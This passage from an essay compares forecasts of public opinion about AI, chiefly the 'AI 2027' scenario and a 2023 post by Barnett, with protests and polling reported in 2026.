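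*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the clearest sign that forecasters learned from this mistake. Kokotajlo led the project, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Alexander among those who helped. Both had previously missed the public's fear of AI. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no movement against AI, but in the new one, 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, the public regards AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal jobs, and 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, while 60% disapprove. A tenth of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend. That October, after a leak about a dangerous model, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

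These predictions look right in direction, though the predicted protests may be too large. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a wave of demonstrations in early 2026, including one against several AI companies that drew up to 500 people by its organisers' count and another of 200 against data centres in Virginia. The predicted unpopularity looks more accurate, since the real balance of −20 for AI is more than halfway to the −35 predicted for OpenBrain, with months to go. The prediction that a fifth of Americans will name AI as the top problem is as bold as the higher Metaculus estimate and is open to the same objection.

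The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions about technical progress, revenue and computing power, but not public opinion. It had little to grade on that topic because the scenario's account of that year hardly mentions the public.

In *AI 2027*, the public's dislike of AI has little effect for a long time. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular but fears losing to China, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance and carries on. Barnett made nearly the opposite forecast in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* in November 2023. He predicted that rules would get stricter as AI became more powerful and the public grew more afraid of losing control of it. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He was right that the fears would grow. No such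 federal requirement has passed so far, but his forecast has another eight years to run.
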